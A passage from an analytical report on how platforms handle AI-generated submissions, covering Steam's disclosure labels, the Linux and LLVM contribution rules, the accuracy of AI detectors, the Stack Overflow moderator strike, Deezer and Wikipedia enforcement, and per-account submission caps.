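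Valve asks developers for a detailed description of their AI use but evidently accepts very little detail. One developer quoted in PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* in June 2026 had used AI only for the logo images on the store page and promised that none would appear in the game. Many other developers that week disclosed generated music and other assets, and all of the games carry the same label.

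In January 2026 Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure form. The original listed code among its examples, so developers who used a coding assistant had to disclose it. The new form, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, excludes "efficiency gains" from AI tools. It covers content that ships with the game and reaches players, such as artwork, sound, narrative and translation, as well as the store page. An industry newsletter quoted in PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* took this to mean that developers need not mention coding assistants. On that reading, a game programmed entirely by an AI agent needs no label if people made the art, sound and text. Valve's documentation page still had the old wording in March 2026, so a developer who read only that page would have disclosed more than the form required.

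When YouTube introduced its disclosure rule in March 2024, it asked creators to label only material that viewers could mistake for real people, places or events. It reserved the right to add the label itself if a creator did not.

### Answering for the work: Linux and LLVM

Everyone who submits a change to the Linux kernel, which runs most servers and every Android phone, adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to contribute it. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who signs must review all the generated code, check that its licence is compatible and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and model version.

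The rule came out of a meeting of Linux kernel maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a documented consensus at the meeting and promised to write it, but did not commit to enforcing it.

LLVM, a toolkit that many programming languages use to turn source code into runnable programs, lets contributors use any tool, but they must name it, as It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* reported. They must also read and review everything the tool produces before asking anyone else to. Before requesting a review, they should be confident that the work deserves a maintainer's limited time, and they must be ready to explain it when reviewers ask. Newcomers should start with small changes that they fully understand. The project had always had nuisance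 contributions and managed without a formal policy, but LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* cites a rise in AI-assisted ones during 2025.

This design fits what the reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted: a change that somebody had explained, tested and would maintain. Maintainers also don't have to prove that a machine wrote a change, because a contributor who cannot explain it has broken the rule whether or not they used AI.

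Its weakness is that an agent can answer questions on the sender's behalf. In the earlier example, reviewers receive 500 submissions a week, 25 of them good, and spend 440 minutes for each good one. If they first send every sender a question, at five minutes each, and drop anyone who does not reply, the time per good submission falls to 380 minutes when 200 of the bad senders do not reply. If agents reply to every question, it rises to 540 minutes, because reviewers do all the old work plus 2,500 minutes of correspondence. The question saves time only if more than 125 of the 475 bad senders fail to answer it.

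Kernel developers also disagree about whether naming the tool is worth the trouble. The main guide to submitting changes at first omitted the requirement, and Corbet, in *docs*, proposed adding a short mention. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed in July shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names give software companies free advertising and are of little use to reviewers. According to the covering message, at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting changes. Another patch, *Documentation*, proposed dropping the attribution requirement but keeping the rules on responsibility.

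### How many people disclose

Steam has the best figures because anyone can read its AI labels. The largest census is *Three years of AI on Steam* by Sulka Haro, head of the game studio Mainframe Industries, who writes as fragwyz. Haro checked the store pages of 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026, and GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* gives the share that disclosed AI use each year. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, a Japanese trade report by 松本 (2026), and Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) give monthly figures for autumn 2026.

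| Period | New Steam games that disclose AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1.7% | 松本 |
| 2024 | 10.9% | GamesRadar+ |
| 2025 | 19.9% | GamesRadar+ |
| 2026, to July | 30.8% | GamesRadar+ |
| October 2026 | 49.9% | 松本 |
| November 2026 | 53% | Output Lag |

The counts may not cover exactly the same games, but the share is clearly rising. In July, Haro projected that it would reach half in 2027 or 2028.

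These figures count only disclosed AI use, so Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, treat them as minimums. They also cite an industry survey in which 36 percent of games professionals used AI tools at work. That figure cannot be used to check Steam's, because it counts people rather than games and includes uses, such as planning and coding, that Valve no longer asks about.

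The timing of the labels gives a better clue to compliance. Haro used archived copies of store pages to find when each label first appeared. Among AI games with significant revenue, 22 percent added the label after release, one of them 20 months later. If the AI content was there from the start, at most 78 percent of these games disclosed on time. The true rate would be lower, because the sample excludes games that never disclosed their AI use. However, some developers may have added AI content in a later update, and others released their games before the disclosure form existed.

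The late labels cluster around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its disclosure form. Haro interprets this as a compliance sweep. If Haro is right, the new form's narrower question led to more disclosure than the old, broad one, perhaps because developers could now tell what it covered.

Compliance looks much worse in code, where only 14 percent of the slop pull requests in Vanderose's sample included a disclosure. The sample contains the least conscientious senders by design, so the rate for AI-assisted code in general is probably higher. But a disclosure rule matters most for these senders. curl's attempt to have people declare AI use in security reports also failed.

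### What honesty costs

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that developers complain the AI disclosure label attracts bad reviews, no matter how good the game is or how little AI went into it. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, called the label a "Scarlet Letter" in an interview covered by Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*. Epic's store competes with Steam, so he is not neutral, but the sales figures give his view some support.

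*AI in Games* (Burton, 2025), an analysis for the games-data firm Game Oracle, gives the most careful estimate of how disclosing AI use affects a game's sales. Outsiders cannot see sales, so Burton used the number of reviews in the first month after release as a stand-in. Of the 9,879 paid games in the sample, from January to October 2025, 17.9 percent disclosed AI. These games had only slightly fewer reviews than the rest in the raw data. Among games with similar publishers, developer experience and type, however, those that disclosed AI had about 53 percent fewer reviews, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. The gap appeared among games that would otherwise have done well, while AI made no difference for low-quality games.

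The label alone probably does not do this much damage. Burton calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the gap if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22 percent. A tight budget or a rushed schedule could plausibly do both, though Burton meant the calculation as reassurance. GamesRadar+ also reported a survey in which only 31 percent of Steam users had a problem with AI in games. Even if all of them refused to buy, sales would fall by less than a third, unless the early losses also made the game less visible in the store.

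Haro found a gap of similar size with a simpler method. Among games launched in the same month, those with the AI disclosure label reached 100 reviews (roughly 3,000 sales) at about 55 percent of the rate of the others, and the ratio had not improved in two years. This comparison does not adjust for publisher or experience, but it contradicts news coverage that said Haro had shown AI games to be just as likely to fail as other games.

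Ratings suffer less than sales. Madanamootoo and Alla, who both co-founded AI companies, found that the median disclosed game in their sample had 85.9 percent positive reviews, about normal for Steam. In Burton's data, among games with at least 100 reviews, the median rating was about 4 percent higher for games without the label. Both results would make sense if people who dislike AI don't buy the games, because they would then rarely review them.

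In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words such as "AI-generated", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy". Their main comparison used 5,665 reviews of 70 games labelled as using AI and 936 reviews of 19 unlabelled games. The keyword rate was 22.3 percent for labelled games and 17.2 percent for unlabelled ones. The gap of about 5 points has a confidence interval from −3 to 13, so it could be zero. With only 19 unlabelled games, the study could have detected only a large effect. Many of the keywords are also ordinary insults, which would explain why they turn up so often in reviews of games that disclosed nothing.

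None of these studies isolates the label's effect on buyers. They compare games that disclosed AI with all other games, so their results also reflect how AI, or the circumstances in which people choose it, affects the game itself. An honest developer cares about the difference between two AI games, one labelled and one not. Haro's late labels would allow something close to that comparison, since someone could check whether a game's sales dropped more after its label appeared than those of similar games did at the same age.

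### Why disclosure unravels

A developer who has used AI has to weigh the sales lost to a label against the risk of being caught without one. Suppose a game would sell 1,000 copies unlabelled, and the label really does reduce sales by 53 percent. A developer who discloses the AI use sells 470 copies. One who hides it sells 1,000, or none if Valve finds out at once and removes the game. Hiding it therefore sells more copies on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 53 percent, which it surely is for a few generated textures. If the label reduced sales by only 5 percent, disclosure would sell more on average whenever the chance of discovery was above 5 percent.

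The problem can reinforce itself. Developers who have the most to lose and used the least AI have the strongest reasons not to disclose it. The remaining labels are then mostly on careless work, so buyers learn to avoid them, and honest developers who still disclose lose more sales.

Haro compared the disclosure texts of 138 AI games that had at least 1,000 reviews with those of 400 that had fewer than 50. Successful developers wrote more. Of their games, 13 percent disclosed in a single line of ten words or fewer, against 35 percent of the failures. Successful developers were also more likely to play the AI down with words such as "assist" or "supplementary", which 59 percent of them used, against 41 percent of the failures. They apparently believe that buyers hold the label against them.

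Even so, disclosure on Steam has kept rising. Burton's explanation is that developers take a bigger risk by defying a clear rule from the platform that controls their income than by obeying it. Another is that most developers lose nothing by disclosing, since the penalty seems not to affect games that would have sold badly anyway. AI use may also be growing faster than concealment. The labels alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

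Spot checks are the obvious way to catch more undisclosed AI use. Valve compares the disclosure form with the finished game, which will catch an obviously generated picture but cannot show how a convincing one was made. A checker could instead ask for working files, such as layered drawings or recording sessions, and Amazon already reserves the right to request more information about a book. In November 2026, 2,463 new Steam games had no AI label. Checking one in twenty would mean about 123 games a month, which is manageable, but a game with undisclosed AI use would have at most a 5 percent chance of being caught.

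Heavier penalties would make those checks a stronger deterrent. If a developer caught hiding AI use had older games removed too, and so lost the equivalent of 10,000 sales, a discovery rate of 5.3 percent would be enough to deter hiding, even if the label halved sales. But someone with a single throwaway game has no older games to lose, and a penalty that large would seriously harm a developer who was wrongly accused.

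The remaining option is to reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use. Amazon's design goes furthest, because buyers never see the disclosure and so cannot hold it against the seller, but it leaves them no better informed. LLVM reduces the penalty by accepting any tool and judging the work. A store could get part of the benefit by promising not to rank labelled items lower in its own search results, though it cannot make buyers indifferent to the label. For most platforms, reducing the penalty looks more practical than trying to catch everyone who conceals AI use, because detection gets harder as the tools improve.

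### What labels can do for buyers

Labels have not reduced the number of submissions. Steam released a record 5,253 games in November 2026, up from 2,887 in September. In Haro's census, releases without a label grew from about 1,030 to about 1,320 a month between the introduction of the rule and mid-2026, while labelled releases grew from about 13 to about 530. Output Lag reported that Valve had cancelled its February 2027 festival of game demos, citing long review delays. Valve blamed the volume of games and did not mention AI.

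A disclosure label was unlikely to slow the flood of submissions, because it reduces a seller's expected sales by some fraction, and people who upload slop expect few sales per item. Haro estimates that the median game with any reviews earns about $300.

Buyers can still use labels to choose games. GamesRadar+'s *As Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney blasts Valve over Steam AI disclosures* describes an independent developer's tool that makes the notices more prominent and hides AI games from search results. 松本 noted that players have asked for such a filter on Steam itself. But with half of new games labelled, the filter would hide games with a generated logo along with games that are generated throughout.

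Players already look for signs of AI themselves, and *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* attributes this to labels that leave out what they want to know. The paper recommends that developers state which assets AI generated, how people checked or reworked those assets, and why they used AI. Valve could have developers list the generated assets through tick boxes for art, voices, music, writing and translation. Buyers could then filter out games with generated art but keep those with machine translation, and a game with one generated texture would no longer carry the same label as a game made almost entirely by AI.

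## Detecting machine-generated work and handling wrong accusations

Platforms need to detect machine-generated work to enforce a ban on it or, if they ask for disclosure instead, to catch people who conceal their AI use. They can look for evidence in the submission itself or in the account that sent it. Every method makes mistakes, and a false positive punishes someone who followed the rules, so platforms also need a way to correct wrong accusations.

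### What counts as evidence

Text detectors look for statistical patterns. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so some detectors use another model to score how predictable each word is and treat very predictable text as suspect. Others compare the scores that two models give the same passage. Classifiers such as the commercial tool Pangram are trained on large collections of text known to be written by humans or by machines. An operator can now paste the text into a leading general-purpose model and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it.

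Audio detectors look for marks that a music generator leaves in the sound. Many generators work on a compressed version of the music and then expand it into a full recording. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) explains that parts of this process can leave peaks at particular frequencies, which software can find even when listeners don't notice them. Ordinary editing also alters the frequencies, and a detector may mistake those changes for a generator's marks.

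A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds on purpose, such as a slight preference for certain words or tiny changes to a picture, and anyone with the right key can test for it. A provenance record is a signed entry in a file that names the tool that made or edited it. Both are strong evidence when present, but their absence doesn't show that a person made the work, because some generators add neither, rewriting weakens a text watermark, and a provenance record is lost when someone takes a screenshot or copies the words into a form.

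Reviewers can also spot signs such as a chatbot's greeting left at the top of an article or a reference to a paper that does not exist. Finally, platforms can look at how quickly and repetitively an account posts. Somebody who posts dozens of long answers in an hour probably did not type them. This evidence does not depend on writing style, but it cannot prove who wrote a particular piece.

### How accurate the tools are

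Researchers measure how often a detector accuses innocent people by running it on text that a person almost certainly wrote, usually because it predates ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays that applicants sent to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2022. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015. The research group Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 authors, and The Decoder reported the results. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to a professional editing service. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Pangram, pooled 24 public datasets in *Frontier models need only one text*.

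| Test | Human text | Share wrongly flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English documents | Pangram: none. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model: one document |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | Pangram: 0 to 0.1%. GPTZero: 0.1 to 0.3% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | Pangram and GPTZero: none |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Pangram and GPTZero: none. Originality.ai: 3.8% |
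| Park and colleagues | Second-language manuscripts, 2018–2022 | 13 public research detectors: 0 to 100% |

Finding no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy when the sample is small. By a common rule of thumb, a tool that makes no errors in n trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 ÷ n. That limit is about 1 percent for the test on 306 abstracts and about 0.03 percent for the test of Pangram on 9,687 documents.

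The results in the last row differ because the studies tested different tools. Park and colleagues tested free detectors from published research, the kind a volunteer project might use, and several flagged nearly every manuscript. A University of Chicago study summarised in BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that open-source tools misclassified up to 78 percent of human text, while Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors. According to Chicago Booth, even the commercial tools were less accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words, which is a problem for sites that collect short reviews or comments.

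The rate of wrong flags also depends on which verdicts count. Pangram and GPTZero can return a verdict of "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. When Isley and colleagues counted only Pangram's "AI" verdicts, the tool wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.2 to 0.5 percent of applicants, depending on the year. When they also counted "mixed" verdicts, the figure rose to between 6 and 12 percent.

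Detectors also catch nearly all plain machine text. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of fully generated documents. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checked documents for $27 per 1,000, compared with $376 for Pangram.

When Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite genuine abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the results and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. The instructions invited more than a grammar check, so these rates do not apply to people who only use AI to correct punctuation. But when the researchers ran machine-written versions through software sold to disguise such text, more than 96 percent passed both detectors. A writer who openly polishes her own work with AI is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who uses this software to hide machine-written text.

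A moderator who asks a general-purpose model whether a machine wrote an anonymous post could easily learn the author's identity too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could often identify the author of a human-written text, including the username behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users.

### Why the same detector can be right or wrong

The share of accusations that are wrong depends on both the detector's accuracy and the proportion of submissions that are machine-generated. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 submissions, 10 percent of them machine-generated. Its detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human work. The platform then makes 90 correct accusations and 45 wrong ones, so a third of its accusations are wrong.

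| Machine-generated share | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 40% | 360 | 30 | 8% |

An honest sender runs the same 5 percent risk of a wrong accusation in every row, including the last. In a real flood, machine-generated work mostly adds to the human work rather than replacing it. If human submissions stay at 900 while machine-generated ones grow from 100 to 600, the machine-generated share reaches 40 percent and only 8 percent of accusations are wrong, but the platform still accuses 45 innocent people.

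A detector that catches 97 percent of machine-generated submissions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of human ones would do far better. If a tenth of submissions were machine-generated, about one accusation in 98 would be wrong. If only 1 percent were, about one in eleven would be wrong.

Regular contributors face a larger risk than these figures suggest, because each submission is another chance of an error. With a 5 percent false positive rate and independent errors, someone who posts 20 answers has a 64 percent chance of at least one wrong flag. Errors are probably not independent, since they tend to depend on a person's writing style. Some people will then never be wrongly flagged while others are flagged repeatedly, and a rule that suspends users after repeated flags would affect the latter most.

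Automatic rejection is therefore hard to defend with the weaker detector. If 10 percent of submissions were machine-generated, it would turn away one human submission for every two machine-generated ones. Flagging work for human review does less damage, but only if the reviewer has better evidence. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to guess which essays were AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality.

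Reviewers should therefore judge the work before they see the flag. The flag can still be used to save time, by choosing which pieces they read last or which senders they ask for drafts. People who often write with AI seem to be much better at judging authorship than the admissions officers, according to a study covered in eSchool News' *Study* (2025), so a platform that wants people to judge authorship should choose them carefully.

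### The Stack Overflow strike

Volunteer moderators enforced Stack Overflow's ban on machine-generated answers and could suspend an account for 30 days at the first offence. On 29 May 2023 the company privately instructed them to stop, and Stack Exchange (2023) published the instruction in full two months later.

The company had run detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, and they flagged 32 percent, give or take 6 points. Requiring two detectors to agree cut the rate to about 12 percent, and accepting a flag from either raised it to about 50 percent. The company concluded that half of the posts flagged by either tool could be human, which confuses the share of human posts that are flagged with the share of flagged posts that are human. If a method flags half of all human posts and catches every generated one, half of its flags are wrong only when a third of all posts are generated.

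It also argued that the suspensions were biased against people who write in a second language. It did not know users' native languages, so it compared countries. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for using GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, as expected from their share of activity. The ratio was 2.7 for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States. One user replied that people in some countries might simply use ChatGPT more. Later evidence makes that plausible. Isley and colleagues found AI-written essays from 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones in 2025, with no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

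Under the instruction, moderators had to ignore reports based on intuition as well as those based on detectors, and could treat only an author's freely given admission as proof. Text obviously pasted from a chatbot, complete with a mention of its knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend people who posted floods of bad answers, as long as the reason was quality.

The public version, which appeared a day later, called only for a very strict standard of evidence. On 5 June moderators announced a strike. They argued in an open letter that the company had in effect permitted nearly all AI-generated answers, which the community had already agreed to forbid. They also objected that nobody had consulted them and that they could not publish the stricter private text to show how far it differed from the public one.

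The two sides did not directly address each other's arguments about the evidence. Zoe, a moderator who spoke to DevClass, said that moderators knew the detectors were unreliable and mostly relied on patterns of behaviour. She argued that the company had shown that detectors were biased, but not that the suspensions were wrong. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, replied that use of the detectors had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people with little or no history on the site, including people who had posted original questions and answers.

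That rise doesn't settle the question, because people who paste chatbot answers to collect reputation points would also have new accounts. The moderators didn't offer an error rate of their own either. Carefully reviewing a few hundred suspended accounts would have given both sides better evidence than the detector test or the country comparison.

The company said that 11 percent of moderators across its network were on strike, and later raised the figure to 22 percent. Zoe counted 15 strikers among the 24 active moderators on Stack Overflow itself. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, their tool for catching spam, and a moderator quoted in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* said that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more.

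Three negotiators from each side reached an agreement on 2 August, and the organisers called off the strike five days later. Moderators could again remove a post based on one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones, but had to be able to explain a decision if staff asked. Stack Exchange kept the list of signs secret at the moderators' request, because publishing it would help people avoid detection. Beaudette apologised to moderators who had read the earlier text as an accusation of racism.

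The company also agreed to stop ordering moderation actions that no public policy supported, and to let moderators comment on new policies before they took effect. It promised to warn users who pasted text into the answer box. DevClass also mentions a procedure for cases where the company breaks its agreement with moderators. One moderator wrote that, apart from the length of suspensions, his work was more or less back to what it had been.

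### Deezer's tags and Wikipedia's quick deletions

The music service Deezer uses software to detect machine-generated tracks, while Wikipedia's volunteers look for signs that any reader can see. Deezer began scanning new tracks in early 2025. Its researchers, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, had trained a classifier that distinguished real recordings from artificial reconstructions with 99.8 percent accuracy. They warned that this accuracy might not hold for altered audio or for generators not represented in the training data. Deezer has since extended detection to the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and hopes to detect new ones without training on examples of each.

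Deezer labels albums that contain fully generated tracks and keeps those tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) announced a switch that will also remove them from a user's search results by the end of 2026. By August 2026, Deezer had detected more than 42 million such tracks. It excludes fraudulent plays from royalties, and in July it began deleting generated tracks that attracted fake plays or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

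Detection also lets Deezer count AI-generated uploads. The earlier figures below come from We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026), ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

| Date | Fully generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads | Reported by |
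|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | We Rave You |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | ChannelNews |
| Mid-2025 | 30,000 | 28% | We Rave You |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | not given | Music In Africa |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | Music In Africa |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | Music In Africa |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | Wendel |

The counts and shares of generated tracks imply that the rest of the intake stayed between roughly 77,000 and 95,000 tracks a day from early 2025 to April 2026. So the generated music came on top of human music, and the number of musicians at risk of a wrong label hardly changed. If the tool misjudged 0.2 percent of about 90,000 human tracks, it would mislabel 180 a day. These would be a tiny fraction of all labels, but each would deprive a musician of most chances to reach new listeners. Deezer told French radio that it filters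 out 99.9 percent of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often it mislabels human music.

Deezer could hardly rely on listeners to identify generated music. In a survey it commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of people failed to tell two generated songs from a real one. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that 74 percent of streaming users believed their playlists had no fully generated music, while 57 percent of the people who joined Deezer in October had at least one such track. The two figures describe different groups, and the second depends on Deezer's own detector, which the company now sells to others.

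In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete a machine-generated article immediately if nobody seems to have checked it. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion. 404 Media first reported the change in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* lists two grounds for deletion. One is a phrase addressed to the person using the chatbot, such as one offering "your article". The other is bad references, meaning works that do not exist or have nothing to do with the subject, such as beetle research in an article on computing.

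Editors have also compiled stylistic signs of machine-generated text, including frequent dashes, "moreover" and promotional adjectives, but *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* notes that these features alone do not justify deletion. Many people like dashes, whereas an invented reference is a fault whoever wrote the article, so deleting an article for that reason does little harm even if editors are wrong about its authorship.

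The rule catches only people who leave in the greeting or fail to check the references, and fewer articles will contain such faults as models improve. Wikipedia has since added *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*. Once editors establish that someone has a history of AI use, they may undo that person's changes without reviewing each one. This can remove good edits along with bad ones, but any editor may restore the material after checking its sources and rewriting it where necessary.

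### Who gets wrongly flagged

Second-language writers are the best-known victims of false accusations. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports that seven early detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays from an English exam for foreign students, but made almost no errors on essays by American schoolchildren. The exam essays used plainer, more predictable vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording, the detectors were less likely to flag the essays as machine-generated, even though AI had now edited them.

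The better commercial tools seem to have largely solved this problem, at least for the applicants Isley and colleagues studied, but the free ones have not. Park and colleagues also compared manuscripts before and after a human editor corrected the English. Editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25 to 32 percent and lowered another's from 17 to 8 percent.

Flag rates also vary by field. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2 percent in chemistry and 27 percent in theology. Some of the flagged abstracts surely involved AI, so these are not error rates. But Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores, which could put writers at a disadvantage in fields that favor such language.

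According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), there is only anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, and a platform that doesn't know its users' diagnoses would not notice the problem in its own figures.

### What a fair appeal needs

People accused of using AI first need to know the evidence against them. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, but an AI detector usually gives only a score. In May 2026, people accused the author of a story in the magazine *Granta* of using AI. The magazine asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether AI had written the story, and many readers mocked it for doing so. The author turned out to be innocent of misconduct, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues argue that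 the magazine was only a few months early, since current models are much better at detecting AI writing. But even a very accurate model's opinion gives an accused author no specific evidence to rebut.

Wikipedia's rule handles wrong accusations well because an editor can point to a suspect reference and the author can produce the paper if it exists. The Stack Exchange settlement is a compromise. The accused cannot see the list of signs of machine-generated text, but staff outside the original decision can demand a moderator's reasons and check them.

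The accused also need a way to show how they worked. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. A programmer could offer a history of changes. Platforms should ask people in advance to keep such material, but should not treat its absence as evidence of guilt, because some people write a piece in one sitting. This evidence may also become less reliable, since an agent that can write a story can presumably write drafts of it too.

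A different person should then decide the case before the platform imposes any serious penalty. A second detector is more useful when it disagrees with the first. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had called AI-generated. Such a disagreement is a good reason to drop an accusation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both tools may react to the same habits of style.

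Appeals take reviewers' time. In the example with 135 accusations, suppose all 45 innocent people and 30 of the other 90 appeal. At 20 minutes each, the 75 appeals would take 25 hours. The more accurate detector, which wrongly accuses about one person, might lead to 33 appeals and 11 hours of work. A platform that doesn't have time to review appeals should not impose the penalties.

Counting successful appeals will understate a detector's error rate, because many innocent newcomers will leave instead of arguing. An operator with an archive from before ChatGPT can measure the rate by running the detector on old submissions, as Stack Exchange did. If it flagged none of 3,000, its false positive rate on that kind of work would probably be below 0.1 percent. Because writing changes, the operator also needs to repeat the test on recent work that it has good reason to believe is human. Gemini 4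 Carbon flagged 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram judged human, about fifty times its rate on the older documents.

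## Capping how much each person may submit

A platform can enforce a volume cap by counting submissions, without judging who wrote them, so it can't wrongly accuse anyone. But a cap can still turn away good work, and it does nothing against some kinds of flood.

### When a cap helps

Suppose a platform receives 2,000 submissions in a month from 1,000 accounts, of which 950 send one each and 50 send 21 each. A cap of two a month would not affect the 950, but it would limit the other accounts to 100 submissions in total, so the platform would receive 1,050. If 2,000 accounts had each sent one submission, the same cap would have cut nothing. An operator can tell which case applies by counting each account's submissions in a month's log.

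Whether the cap also helps reviewers find good work depends on the quality of the heavy senders' submissions. Suppose a fifth of the submissions from the 950 ordinary accounts, or 190, are good, and each check takes 20 minutes.

| Valid share among the heavy senders | Good submissions without the cap | Good submissions with the cap | Reviewer time per good item without the cap | Reviewer time per good item with the cap |
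|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 211 | 192 | 190 minutes | 109 minutes |
| 60% | 820 | 250 | 49 minutes | 84 minutes |

The cap saves reviewers about 317 hours either way, but the platform loses 19 good submissions if the heavy senders mostly send junk and 570 if they are its best contributors. An operator should therefore read a sample of the heaviest senders' work before setting the cap.

The table assumes that capped senders choose their submissions at random. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that they will choose more carefully, deciding which changes deserve a review before any maintainer sees them. If so, heavy senders who send mostly junk could still get nearly all of their 21 good submissions in. But this requires senders to know their own work, and someone who never read the 21 changes his agent produced can't tell which two are worth sending.

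A cap also applies to each account rather than each person. Someone who wants to send 21 submissions a month under a monthly cap of two needs 11 accounts, which are easy to create on a site where anyone can register with an email address.

### What to count

Caps with the same annual total can have very different effects depending on the period they cover. A cap of three a day and a cap of 90 a month allow about the same amount of work, but only the daily cap stops an agent from sending 90 pieces in one night. Honest contributors, however, often submit work in bunches. A student who has just finished a thesis may have six chapters ready and then nothing for a year, so a long period suits her much better. A platform could limit bursts and still accommodate her by letting unused allowance build up to some ceiling. Amazon and arXiv instead reset the allowance every week or month, so someone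 who has sent nothing for a year has no extra allowance saved up.

GitHub limits how many submissions a person can have open at once, so how often someone can submit depends on how quickly reviewers decide. With a limit of two, one person can send about 12 submissions a month to a project that takes five days to decide on each, but only two a month to a project that takes 30 days. Nobody has to adjust the limit when reviewers fall behind.

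A cap on open submissions limits an account less the faster maintainers reject its work, because each rejection frees a slot. If maintainers close junk within ten minutes, an agent allowed two open submissions could in principle send 12 an hour. They would presumably block such an account after the first few, but then the block, rather than the cap, would stop the flood.

Counting rejected submissions closes this gap, but it also means that a good paper wrongly declined by a moderator counts against its author's limit.

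Exempting trusted people from the cap reduces the loss of good work, and in the example it could save most of the 570 good submissions in the second row. But someone has to decide who is trusted, and newcomers start without an exemption. If a platform exempts most of its established contributors, its cap mainly restricts newcomers.

### Amazon: from three a day to two a week

Amazon already limited new titles on its self-publishing service when it announced in September 2023 that it was "lowering the volume limits". The announcement did not give the new limit, but Amazon later confirmed to the Authors Guild that it was three titles a day. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*, the earlier limit was higher, but Amazon would not say what it was.

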